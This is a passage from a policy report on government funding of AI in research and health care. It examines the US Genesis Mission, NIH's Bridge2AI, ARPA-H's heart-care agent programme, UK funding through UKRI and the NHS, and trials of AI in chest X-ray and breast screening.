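The same research can also increase the supply of fossil fuels. DOE's challenge on underground energy covers oil and gas as well as geothermal heat, and one of its stated aims is to recover more hydrocarbons. Engineers in all three industries need to know how rock fractures and how fluid moves through the cracks. The oil services company Halliburton leads one of the July projects on underground fractures. A programme with a climate aim could have funded only the geothermal work, or at least asked applicants to estimate the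 effect on emissions.

Grid projects are harder to classify because software that helps a utility connect new power stations faster could speed up either a solar farm or a gas plant. DOE wants to serve rising demand from data centres and factories at low cost, which gives a utility no reason to prefer the solar farm unless it is cheaper. Some grid projects, such as a University of Kentucky project on extreme winds, could still help people adapt to climate change.

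Fusion would produce electricity without burning fuel, but no commercial plant exists. A better digital twin may shorten development, but it can't cut emissions until someone builds a fusion power station that works at a reasonable cost. Conventional nuclear power already supplies low-carbon electricity, so Prometheus could have an effect sooner if it halves development times.

DOE also funds climate science under the heading "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy". *The Genesis Mission* (DOE Office of Science, 2026) lists 26 projects under this heading, out of 58 from the office's biological and environmental programme. Half of the 26 study clouds and air turbulence. How clouds respond to warming is one of the largest uncertainties in climate projections, so the results could improve those projections as well as water forecasts. Another project will predict water supplies and flood hazards across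 the mainland United States, which is useful for adaptation.

Three of the cloud projects include the National Center for Atmospheric Research, so the administration is paying for research at a centre it is trying to dismantle. The published documents don't show that DOE officials chose the water label to protect climate research, and water supply is a real concern for power stations. But the awards suggest that climate research can still get federal money when it serves an aim the administration supports.

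Reviewers and managers judge projects against the programme's stated aims, so its label affects their decisions as well as its publicity. A cloud model that improves seasonal water forecasts fits those aims well and would probably be easier to justify than one that only improves estimates of warming in 2100, even if the latter were better science.

### How to measure doubled productivity

Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. DOE has not published a definition of research productivity that would let anyone measure this growth, and officials describe the aim differently. In February 2026 DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) described the aim as doubling "productivity and impact", while in July the White House described it as doubling "R&D output".

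The difference between output and productivity matters because a government could double output just by doubling the budget, without raising productivity, which is output divided by cost. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 million a year and finds 40 useful materials, or 10 per million dollars. With AI, it spends $5 million and finds 60, or 12 per million. Its output has risen by 50% and its productivity by 20%.

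Trump's order requires DOE to report to the president every year on topics such as "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The first report was due by 24 November 2026, and the order does not require DOE to make it public. Publications are a poor measure of scientific progress because AI makes papers quicker to write, so a team could publish twice as many without learning anything more.

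A few of the challenges have targets that outsiders could check. For nuclear power, DOE wants to cut schedules by at least half and operating costs by more than 50%. For the grid, DOE promises in the full description to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by "at least 10%". In the press release, it instead writes "up to 10 percent", which a 1% improvement would satisfy. The fusion challenge has no numerical target.

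Phase I could provide some evidence, because each team has to measure whether AI gives it an advantage. But the teams will be judging their own work while hoping for a much larger award. It would be more reliable to give similar teams the same research problem, some with the platform and some without, and have outsiders compare their results, time and full cost, including computing.

DOE could also use the thousands of rejected applications to help estimate what the funding added. Projects that just missed selection were probably similar to those that just succeeded, so DOE could compare the two groups after several years. Comparing American science before and after the mission would not isolate the mission's effect, because scientists are adopting commercial AI tools anyway and their productivity might have doubled without the mission.

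## US federal funding of AI for health

The Genesis Mission had no health challenges until July 2026, and NSF's institutes on mental health and drug development belong to a general AI programme. Most federal money for medical research comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), mainly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose budget is roughly $48 billion a year. HHS also runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 or older and some disabled people. It shares responsibility with the states for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. HHS can therefore pay both for researchers to develop an AI tool and for doctors to use it.

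### Bridge2AI's datasets

In 2022, NIH started Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI) to produce medical data that researchers could use to train AI without months of preparation. NIH planned to invest $130 million over four years, if funds were available, according to the NIH Common Fund's *Early Press About the Program’s Initial Awards*. That averages $32.5 million a year, or less than 0.1% of NIH's budget.

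The money paid for four datasets, along with software, training and work on ethics. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* lists releases of all four:

| Subject | Contents | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (AI-READI) | Eye scans, heart traces, glucose readings and other tests | Version 3, 2025 |
| Voice | Speech samples linked to diagnoses | Version 3, 2025 |
| Critical care (CHoRUS) | Hospital records | Data manifest, April 2026 |
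| Cells (Cell Maps for AI) | How genes and proteins work in cells | Trial version, October 2025 |

AI-READI collects the widest range of data from each person. Participants with and without diabetes have their eyes photographed and their memory tested, wear glucose and activity monitors, and keep an environmental sensor at home. The team planned to enrol 4,000 people by November 2026, according to *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*. The December 2025 data release covered 2,280 people, according to FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025).

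Bridge2AI's *D4D_-_AI-READI_FAIRHub_v3* reports that the team had approved 539 requests for access to the previous version by July 2025. Users had to agree to study only type 2 diabetes. The team had recruited broadly similar numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white participants, but it removed race, sex and medication from the shared files. This makes participants harder to identify, but it also means that a researcher who trains a model to find diabetic eye disease cannot tell from these files whether the model misses more cases in women than in men.

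PhysioNet, which hosts the voice data, counted 801 registered users who viewed it between August 2025 and July 2026. This total equals the sum of the counts that PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI-Voice* gives for five versions of the data, so anyone who viewed two versions was probably counted twice. Neither a view nor an approved request shows that someone built anything with the data. However, AIM-AHEAD's *Recap of the Bridge2AI 2026 All-Hands Meeting* describes courses in which trainees carry out research on the diabetes and critical-care data.

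### An outside check on the voice data

People with Parkinson's disease often speak differently, so a recording might help doctors detect the disease early. To test this, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues trained an AI model on voice data (*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, 2026). They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random Parkinson's patient as more likely to have the disease than a random healthy person. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

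The model scored 0.843 on all 253 participants, while a simple calculation using only their age scored 0.875. The patients were generally older than the healthy volunteers, and voices change with age, so the model could do well by recognising older voices.

When the researchers compared only people aged 60 to 80, age became nearly useless as a predictor, scoring 0.568, while the AI model scored 0.787. But all 62 Canadians in the dataset had Parkinson's, so the model could have picked up on something about the Canadian clinics, such as their microphones, instead of the disease. When the researchers also removed the Canadians, the model's score fell to 0.726. The voice does seem to carry a signal of Parkinson's, but a much weaker one than the first result suggested.

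Trainees with no experience in the field had spotted the age problem within hours at a 2025 event. They could because NIH had paid for data that outsiders can inspect, one of the conditions for public-interest AI. A company that kept its recordings private might have sold a test based on the first score. The weakness is fairly cheap to fix, since the project mainly needs additional older, healthy volunteers, including some in Canada.

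### Bridge2AI's second stage

In January 2026 an NIH advisory council approved the concept for a second stage, for which officials requested $90 million over five years. That averages $18 million a year, little more than half the first stage's average, and includes the cost of maintaining the existing datasets. According to NIH's minutes, *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026), officials said that data ready for AI were almost nonexistent in 2020 but are now common, and that they want to put the data to use.

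Part of the money will pay for an "Innovation Funnel", a method NIH used to develop COVID-19 tests. Many teams submit short proposals and receive small sums to develop them. Those that look promising get more money and expert help, and the best go on to formal testing. NIH plans to run one funnel for each dataset, all at the same time, for a year.

The rest will support research centres that study how to make medical AI reliable. NIH's *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026), a forecast of the call for proposals, lists $7 million for three to five centres, with awards expected in August 2027, 18 months after the council's vote. Bruce Tromberg, who leads the NIH institute for medical imaging, had told the council that AI is developing too quickly for long timetables. The funnel should suit that pace better than the centres.

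Council member Kent Lloyd recommended that NIH set measurable standards for success before inviting proposals. Based on the voice study, a useful standard would be to require each team to show that its model does better than one that uses only age, sex and clinic.

### ARPA-H's heart programme

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another part of HHS, starts with a product it wants and hires teams to build it. In January 2026 it invited proposals for ADVOCATE, a programme to develop an AI agent that provides care between appointments for people with heart failure or a recent heart attack. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported that the programme is meant to advance the White House's AI Action Plan.

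For example, a patient with heart failure might gain two kilograms in three days, a sign that fluid is building up. The agent would read the weight from a connected scale, ask whether the patient is short of breath, check the medical record, and propose a higher dose of a drug that removes fluid. A second AI system, the supervisory agent, would assess the risk of the proposal and either let the change go ahead or send it to a clinician.

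ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) divides the work into phases, each with its own test:

| Phase | Length | Test | Selected targets for the patient's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 12 months | Invented patient data | Over 85% of actions appropriate; under 5% serious errors |
| 1B | 12 months | Real or simulated patients, compared with cardiologists | Over 95% appropriate; under 3% serious errors |
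| 2 | 15 months | Randomised studies in health systems | Comparison with usual care |

In both parts of phase 1, the agent must also be "non-inferior" to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance. It is less clear what the 3% limit on serious errors applies to. If it applies to each recommendation, an agent that just met it could make nearly 30 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the supervisory agent catches and how many a cardiologist would have made.

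In September 2026 ARPA-H announced awards worth $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing AI agents for patients, and Stanford University will build the system that supervises them. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the results. In Updoc's design, a language model holds the conversation, but each action must be allowed by a separate set of rules written by clinicians.

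The programme manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, has much more control than an NIH official does over an ordinary grant. His team meets the contractors every month and can drop some of them after 12 months and again after 24. To decide which, it considers its own view of the product and the results of studies by an outside evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The second and third periods of the contract are options, and the government has "sole discretion" over whether a team continues, so ARPA-H can stop paying a team without breaking a commitment.

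This arrangement has clear advantages over a five-year grant, because a weak project ends after a year and the teams know in advance what they have to achieve. However, ARPA-H also lists the availability of funding among its reasons for dropping a team, so a contractor could meet every target and still lose its funding. The threat of being dropped is also less credible for Stanford, because ARPA-H chose only one team to build the supervisor and has no replacement if that team fails.

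ARPA-H will spend up to $33.7 million in the first year, more than half the total. This makes sense if the agency expects to have fewer teams later, but it leaves as little as $29 million for the second year of development and the studies with real patients.

Within 24 months, teams must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device can go on sale. The randomised studies start about three months later, so the FDA will receive the applications before anyone knows whether patients who use the agent stay out of hospital or live longer. Researchers will then have about a year to find out, which may be long enough to detect fewer hospital stays, but probably not fewer deaths unless many thousands of patients take part.

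ARPA-H estimates that success would save $28 billion a year on heart failure alone. The randomised studies will be the first real test of that estimate.

### The childhood cancer order

On 30 September 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on using AI to find cures for childhood cancer. It builds on the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, which Trump announced in 2019 and which the Federal Register text describes as an investment of $50 million a year for ten years. The order is meant to expand the initiative, and NIH's *HHS Doubles AI-Backed Childhood Cancer Research Funding* announced that its budget would rise from $50 million to $100 million.

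The scientific case for such a programme is good because childhood cancers are rare. A hospital that sees five children a year with a particular tumour cannot learn much from its own records, but 200 such hospitals would together have 1,000 cases a year. Officials plan to use AI to extract information from health records and insurance claims, and to use the results to design clinical trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Amid funding cuts, White House pledges $100M to pediatric cancer data initiative*. AI would help because much of what doctors record is free text that researchers would otherwise have to read by hand.

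The $100 million in that headline includes $50 million the initiative already had. Steenhuysen of Reuters, citing a White House official, described the rest as an additional $50 million in research grants. This adds $200 million over four years if it is a yearly increase, but only $50 million if it is a single payment. Not all of it is AI funding, since the initiative's main task is to gather and share data.

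As with the Genesis Mission, the order could not provide new money. The extra $50 million had to come either from NIH's existing budget, which would make it mobilised money, or from a later appropriation by Congress.

The order also changed who sets the direction. Axios' *Trump orders $50M for AI in pediatric cancer research* (2025) reports that it gave the task to the Make America Healthy Again Commission, whose members the president appoints, and the White House science office. A president can get attention and money for a neglected disease much faster than a scientific committee can. But childhood cancer already attracts public sympathy, and a disease with less public appeal could wait a long time for a similar order.

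| | Bridge2AI, first stage | ADVOCATE | Childhood cancer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced funding | $130 million over four years | $62.7 million over four years | $50 million added to an existing $50 million |
| What it pays for | Data for many later projects | One system for heart patients | Data and AI research on one group of diseases |
| Who sets the direction | NIH officials and advisers | A programme manager | The president and appointees |

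### The department's AI strategy

HHS released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025) on 4 December, though the document is dated 30 September. The strategy gives no dollar figures. Its five parts cover oversight of AI, shared computing and data, staff training, research, and the delivery of care. According to Insurance Journal's *Health Department Unveils Strategy to Expand its Adoption of AI Tech* (2025), the strategy deals mostly with making the department more efficient and raised questions about the protection of health information.

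HHS had 271 AI systems in use or planned in the 2024 financial year and expected the number to grow by about 70% the following year, which would bring it to around 460. It has also given all its staff access to ChatGPT.

For research, the department promises to fund programmes that set a global standard for AI in medicine, with open models and data where the law allows. For care, it proposes to choose priority conditions, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, and to measure results such as deaths from sepsis and overdoses averted. These are good measures because they track patients' health rather than software use. But HHS sets no targets for them, so it is unclear how large an improvement would count as success.

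Some of HHS's planned safeguards resemble the conditions for public-interest AI. For "high-impact" uses, HHS plans testing before release, independent review, and a safe way to shut down a system that breaks the rules. It also plans contracts that stop suppliers from using its data to train other models without explicit consent. Like the European Commission, HHS favours domestic technology for its shared systems.

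On 23 December 2025, the department asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. JD Supra gives the deadline for comments as 23 February 2026.

### How NIH counts AI grants

Adding up the named programmes would miss most of NIH's AI research, because many scientists use AI in ordinary grants on cancer, the brain or infections. NIH uses a system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization to estimate its spending on a subject. Specialists draw up a list of terms for each category, and software compares the list with the text of every project. For example, the director of NIH's AIDS research office used this system to report that 7% of NIH's HIV research concerns how to deliver treatments in practice.

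A total produced this way depends on how researchers describe their work. A $3 million heart study that spends $100,000 on an AI analysis may count in full as AI research. The same grant can also count under heart disease and ageing, so adding the categories together gives more than NIH spent. When AI becomes fashionable, applicants mention it more often, which raises the total even if the research stays the same. An AI total for NIH is best read as the value of projects that involve AI in some way.

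### Cuts and fewer grants

The new AI funding came while NIH was ending other research. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed NIH to terminate grants worth about $783 million, many of them linked to diversity or gender identity. Bridge2AI's first stage, ADVOCATE and one year of the extra childhood cancer money total about $243 million, less than a third of the value of those grants.

Most of the terminated projects probably did not involve AI, but their loss can still affect medical AI, which needs research on whether tools work equally well for different groups of patients. Jennifer Manly, a Columbia University researcher on the council, warned that cutting equity research makes evidence less likely to hold for the whole population.

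President Trump asked Congress to cut NIH's budget for 2026 by about 40%, but in January of that year NIH officials expected a small increase. Even a stable budget can support far fewer new projects if NIH pays for grants earlier. It has usually paid for a grant one year at a time, but the administration has had it pay for more grants in full at the start. With $100 million for new grants of $500,000 a year over five years, NIH could pay for the first year of 200 grants or the full cost of 40. The difference shrinks in later years because NIH owes nothing more on the 40 grants, but in the meantime 160 teams have to seek funding elsewhere.

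In 2026, NIH capped this practice at its 2025 level. Lloyd told the council that the practice would keep reducing the number of grants and slow scientific progress. A university team that wants to test a new idea on Bridge2AI's data may therefore struggle to fund salaries, even if the data is free.

NIH also lets its institute directors weigh reviewers' scores against strategic priorities, career stage and geography. A director who considers AI a priority can choose an AI project over one with a better score. When a council member asked about an executive order that requires political appointees to review proposals, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, replied that he relies on peer review and the institute directors to select the best science.

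### Who pays when a tool is ready

FDA authorisation allows a company to sell a medical device, but it does not oblige insurers to pay for it. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The service got its own billing code only in 2021 and a national Medicare price in 2022, so for about four years clinics could not count on a standard payment for using it. A better tool trained on AI-READI's eye scans could now use the same code and price if it provides the same kind of service.

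ADVOCATE's agent has no such precedent to follow. Medicare mostly pays for what clinicians and hospitals do, and the agent is supposed to work at night, without a clinician, so that patients need the hospital less. For example, an agent that costs $500 per patient a year would cost a hospital with 1,000 heart-failure patients $500,000 a year. If the agent prevents 100 hospital stays at $10,000 each, Medicare saves $1 million. The hospital loses that income and still has to pay for the agent, although it avoids the cost of treating those patients.

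A payment of $600 per patient would cover the agent's cost and leave Medicare $400,000 better off. Without such a payment, a hospital could decline to buy the agent even if it helped every patient who used it.

Kaiser Permanente both insures and treats its members, so it keeps much of the saving when they stay healthy and may want the agent whatever Medicare decides. Success there would show that the technology works, but a rural hospital that is paid a fee for each service might still be unable to afford it.

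ARPA-H has planned for this problem by having the randomised studies collect data on costs as well as health, which will help Medicare and other insurers decide whether to pay. If the programme keeps to its 39-month schedule, the studies will end around December 2029, so a payment decision based on their full results is unlikely before 2030. Medicaid could take longer, because each state runs its own programme within federal rules. It might cover the agent for patients in one state but not for patients with the same illness in another.

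## AI in the UK's research budget and health service

In the United Kingdom, taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS), which treats most patients free of charge. The government that funds research on a medical AI tool therefore also funds the hospitals that would use it, though from a separate budget. The science ministry pays for most public AI research, while the health department pays for the NHS and many clinical trials.

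### UKRI's £1.6 billion

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026. UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over the four financial years from April 2026, about 4% of its budget. It has six priorities: developing AI technology, using AI in research, training people, widening the use of AI, making it trustworthy, and building the data and computing systems it needs.

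UKRI has not reserved any share of the £1.6 billion for health, clean energy or public services. Under the fourth priority, it aims for "reduced deployment time and cost in NHS, climute, food and energy systems" by 2031, but it has set no budget or target for this. The first actions under the strategy, listed in UKRI's plan for 2026–27, include new research laboratories, AI training for postgraduates, support for small firms and at least four supercomputing services. None is specific to health. The laboratories are part of a £60 million commitment, according to SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, an announcement from a group of universities that will help to run two of them.

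Health and energy have their own lines in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The table adds together the money for government priorities and the money for companies, in millions of pounds:

| | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 | 1,584 |
| Life sciences | 393 | 399 | 374 | 341 | 1,508 |
| Clean energy | 294 | 295 | 293 | 295 | 1,176 |

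AI funding more than doubles over the period, while life sciences funding falls by 13% before adjusting for inflation. Some of the life sciences money will pay for projects that use AI, so UKRI's total for AI in health could be large, but nobody can work it out from these figures. A medical team that uses AI may also find it easier to get money for a new algorithm than for a trial of an existing one, because the AI budget is the one growing.

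The clearest health funding in the announcement is up to £137 million for AI in science, starting with drug discovery. This money is part of the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, which the science ministry published in November 2025 and whose later priorities include fusion energy and quantum technology. Even if all of it were for health and came out of the £1.6 billion, it would be less than 9% of the total. UKRI listed it with two computing investments, worth up to £286 million together, and acknowledged that all three had been announced before.

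Part of the £1.6 billion is for work that UKRI will do on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives no figure for this part and describes it as subject to change. Ministers probably have more say over it than over UKRI's ordinary grants, so its size would help show who decides how the money is used.

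The government's description of the £1.6 billion as a "record" cannot be checked, because UKRI says that its new allocations are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, points out that UKRI's budget from 2026 includes programmes it manages for DSIT, while the 2025–26 figure leaves them out. Unlike the EU's target of €20 billion a year, the £1.6 billion does not include private investment, although UKRI hopes to attract at least £3 of it for every £1 it spends.

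### The NHS AI Lab

The NHS AI Lab was the government's first large fund for AI in the health service. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised it £250 million in August 2019. The UK government's *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence* listed the lab's aims as earlier cancer detection, new dementia treatments and more personalised care. NHSX (2019), the NHS's digital unit at the time, also included a lighter workload for staff among the aims.

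The Lab probably received about £140 million, only 56% of what Hancock had announced. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024) reported that the health department had cut the total to £139 million, including £14.5 million for 2024–25. The £139 million figure came from NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England. It is close to the £143.5 million given in *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* by Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that helped to evaluate the Lab. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* gives £170 million, without explaining the difference.

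About £113 million of this went to 83 projects through a competition for companies and NHS research teams, an average of £1.4 million each. The rest paid for work on ethics and regulation and for a database of chest images from Covid-19 patients. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* describes four phases in the competition, from testing whether an idea was feasible to using a product at several sites. Thirteen technologies from the early rounds were in the last phase.

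Arden & GEM reports that the NHS AI Lab played a pivotal role in coordinating the development, testing and regulation of medical AI. But *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the evaluators also wanted national support to expand and sustain successful projects. A hospital that tests a tool with a grant has to pay the licence fee from its own budget when the grant ends. Pritesh Mistry of the King's Fund, a health think tank, told Digital Health News in 2024 that short-term funding was one of the main difficulties with new technology in the NHS.

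### Buying AI for chest scans

In 2023 NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund gave hospitals £21 million to buy software that was already on the market. The software examines chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer. The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts (NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals), an average of about £318,000 per trust.

The trusts belonged to regional imaging networks, and each network chose one product for all its members. The software marks suspicious areas on a scan and, in most networks, moves urgent cases up the list. A radiologist or radiographer examines the scan before looking at the AI result. The software therefore can't shorten the first reading, but it may mark something the reader missed or get an urgent scan read sooner.

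*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, covers the roll-out in ten networks from March to September 2024, with a closer look at six trusts in three of them. The researchers conducted 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The health department's research arm, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), paid for the study but had no part in its design or analysis. One network did not take part because it had serious trouble with the software, so the study may understate the difficulties.

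NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and trusts to start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers followed closely signed in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts (36%) were using the tools. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 (65%) were.

Some of this delay came from an unrealistic timetable, which allowed about four months from the fund's launch to signed contracts. Reaching two-thirds of trusts in a year and a half is a reasonable result for a technology that many staff had never bought. But the researchers also identified causes of delay that a longer timetable would not remove.

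The first difficulty was the purchase. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some panel members were not confident they could tell them apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical material and often did not adapt their plans to local computer systems. Losing bidders then questioned the decisions, in some cases alleging bias or bringing legal challenges. Even after choosing a supplier, a network could not sign a contract for its members. In some networks, one trust signed a contract that the others agreed to adopt, while in others every trust signed its own.

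Installation caused more delay because trusts store and manage scans on different systems, and engineers often had to connect the same AI product again at each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common image archive, which delayed installation but should make the next AI product easier to install.

Each trust also ran its own safety and data protection checks, with its own forms, and some committees rarely met. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the risks with the team, which sped up approval. A fuller report on the same study, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), describes how much a dedicated project manager helped. Without one, clinical staff did the coordination on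 top of their normal work, often during a busy winter.

Equality and openness to patients, two of the conditions for public-interest AI, got less attention. Every network had to consider equality when scoring bids, but this seldom affected the choice, and some staff saw it as a formality. Two networks had no plans to tell patients that software would examine their scans.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

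The roll-out was too late for the researchers to study whether patients benefited. The protocol for a second phase, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers impact, costs and patients' experiences, but results from that phase seem not to have appeared by late 2026. It may also be hard to compare performance before and after the software arrived. The fund required the earlier figures, but seven of the ten networks had trouble producing them quickly, partly because the data was held in separate systems.

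Better evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English trusts. AI software flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. According to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, the median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, adds that faster reporting did not speed up the rest of the patient's care, including the start of treatment.

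A patient with a suspicious X-ray usually needs a CT scan and a specialist appointment, and often a biopsy. The NHS aims to start cancer treatment within 62 days of a family doctor's referral, and 13 hours is less than 1% of that. If the next free CT appointment is in ten days, an earlier X-ray report makes little difference.

In June 2026, three months after UCLH announced the trial's results, the government extended the fund. Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding* reports that £20 million will bring AI for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. About half the trusts were already using it. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, ministers said they expected the tools to help more patients start treatment within the 62 days.

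The trial gives little support for that expectation. Digital Health News' *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* reports early government data showing that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If that wording is accurate, it compares an average with the hardest cases, which would make almost any change look like an improvement.

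The purchase could still be worthwhile. LungIMPACT changed the order in which radiologists read scans but nothing else in the patient's care. One network in the diagnostic fund also introduced a code for X-rays that strongly suggest cancer, which requires a CT scan within 72 hours. A trial that combined the software with a rule like this would be a better test of the government's claim, if hospitals had the scanners and staff to follow it. Apart from any gain in speed, the software may also find cancers that a tired radiologist would miss.

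### The EDITH trial

The government is funding a large trial of AI in breast screening before it decides whether to buy the technology for the whole service. The trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), aims to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer* puts the government's support, through NIHR, at £11 million, while CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts it at £10 million. These figures work out to about £15 to £17 per woman.

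At present two experts read every mammogram, and a third expert or a panel decides if they disagree. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public register, sets out two alternatives to compare with this:

| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two experts |
| AI as second reader | One expert, then AI to look for cancers the expert missed |
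| AI first | AI rates the likelihood of cancer; one expert reads low-likelihood images and two read the others |

A computer randomly assigns whole clinic days to the three groups, so all the women who attend a centre on the same day have the same kind of screening. Women take part unless they opt out. Each centre is also randomly assigned one approved AI product, and near the end of the trial the researchers will compare the products on the same images. The NHS should then be able to decide whether to buy an AI product and which one to choose.

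The researchers set two main tests in advance. To count as a meaningful improvement, AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard screening and cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 for further checks. Each group should have about 220,000 women, so these limits equal 220 more cancers and 440 more recalls. The trial has to be this large because breast cancer is rare among the women screened. If experts find nine cancers per 1,000 women, chance could easily produce a difference of one per 1,000 in a small trial, but it would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.6 per 1,000 with 220,000 women in each group.

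The first test, which looks for improvement, does not fit especially well with one of the trial's practical aims, saving staff time. An AI system that found as many cancers as two experts would fail the test but could still free a good deal of staff time. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, which requires 4.2 million readings. If AI replaced the second reader, it could save up to 2.1 million of these, though resolving extra disagreements would take up some of the time saved. The researchers will also measure workload and cost, so the NHS will have the figures to consider such a system.

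EDITH is already behind schedule. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave a start date of April 2025, and the register later gave May 2026. The first centre, in Cambridge, had started recruiting by 23 November 2026, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. If recruitment takes the planned three years, it will end in late 2029, and the first results on cancer detection are unlikely before then. Results on interval cancers, which appear between screenings, will take about three more years. They matter because finding more cancers is of limited use if just as many women still develop symptoms before their next appointment.

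If AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, then for each year it waits, the screening service will miss the chance to find about 2,100 cancers earlier. But if AI causes three needless recalls per 1,000, buying it now would send about 6,300 more women a year for unnecessary tests. Suppliers will have replaced some of the products by 2030, but the researchers plan to develop a way of monitoring AI after a national roll-out, which could help the NHS judge the newer versions without another trial of the same size.

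The chest fund shows why evidence should come before installation. The government launched it in 2023, and hospitals began using the tools in 2024. In 2026, LungIMPACT showed that reading urgent X-rays first did not speed up diagnosis, but by the middle of that year about half of trusts had the tools. Hospitals can decline a product much more easily than they can remove one that staff have spent a year installing. The EU's screening call has a similar weakness because it pays hospitals to install systems and collect evidence at the same time.

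### Tools, staff and computer systems

Whether a government should pay for more AI tools depends on the disease. There were already plenty of products for chest X-rays. Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, and two won all the contracts the networks had awarded. Breast screening also has several approved products, but the NHS won't know how well they work in its own clinics until EDITH's results are out. Other aims of the AI Lab, such as new dementia treatments, still need the kind of basic research UKRI funds.

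Staff time is the hardest shortage to solve with AI, because hospitals need staff to introduce it. Radiology departments with long backlogs could gain the most from the software but have the least time to choose, test and learn it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the evidence from LungIMPACT and the chest fund also supports it.

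An earlier national programme to fix the NHS's computer systems ran from about 2002 to 2011 and was supposed to give every patient an electronic record by 2010. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, which compares three national programmes, puts this one's funding at £12.7 billion. More than a decade after the programme ended, engineers were still connecting the same AI product separately to each trust's systems. Suppliers could remove part of this problem by designing products that work with all the common systems, and the NHS could make this a condition of bidding.

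Networks should get better at purchasing with practice. They already shared documents and advice, and a panel that has compared six bids will do it faster the next time. Project management is also cheap compared with the £21 million software programme. If a manager costs £70,000 a year, one for each of 12 networks would cost about £1.7 million over two years, or 8% of that amount.

The new £20 million may be harder to spend well than the first round of funding. If it all goes to the 58 acute trusts that were not in the first programme, each will get about £345,000, only slightly more than the first group received. The first trusts belonged to networks that had applied for the money, so they were probably better prepared than the remaining ones. Trusts with older computer systems and fewer staff to spare will need more help with installation, and the new funding leaves little extra to pay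 for it.

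## Canada's move from research funding to a health mission

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy, AI for All, with health as its first mission. A mission is a funding programme built around a stated social or technical target instead of a discipline. The federal government has therefore promised better results from hospitals, which the provinces run.

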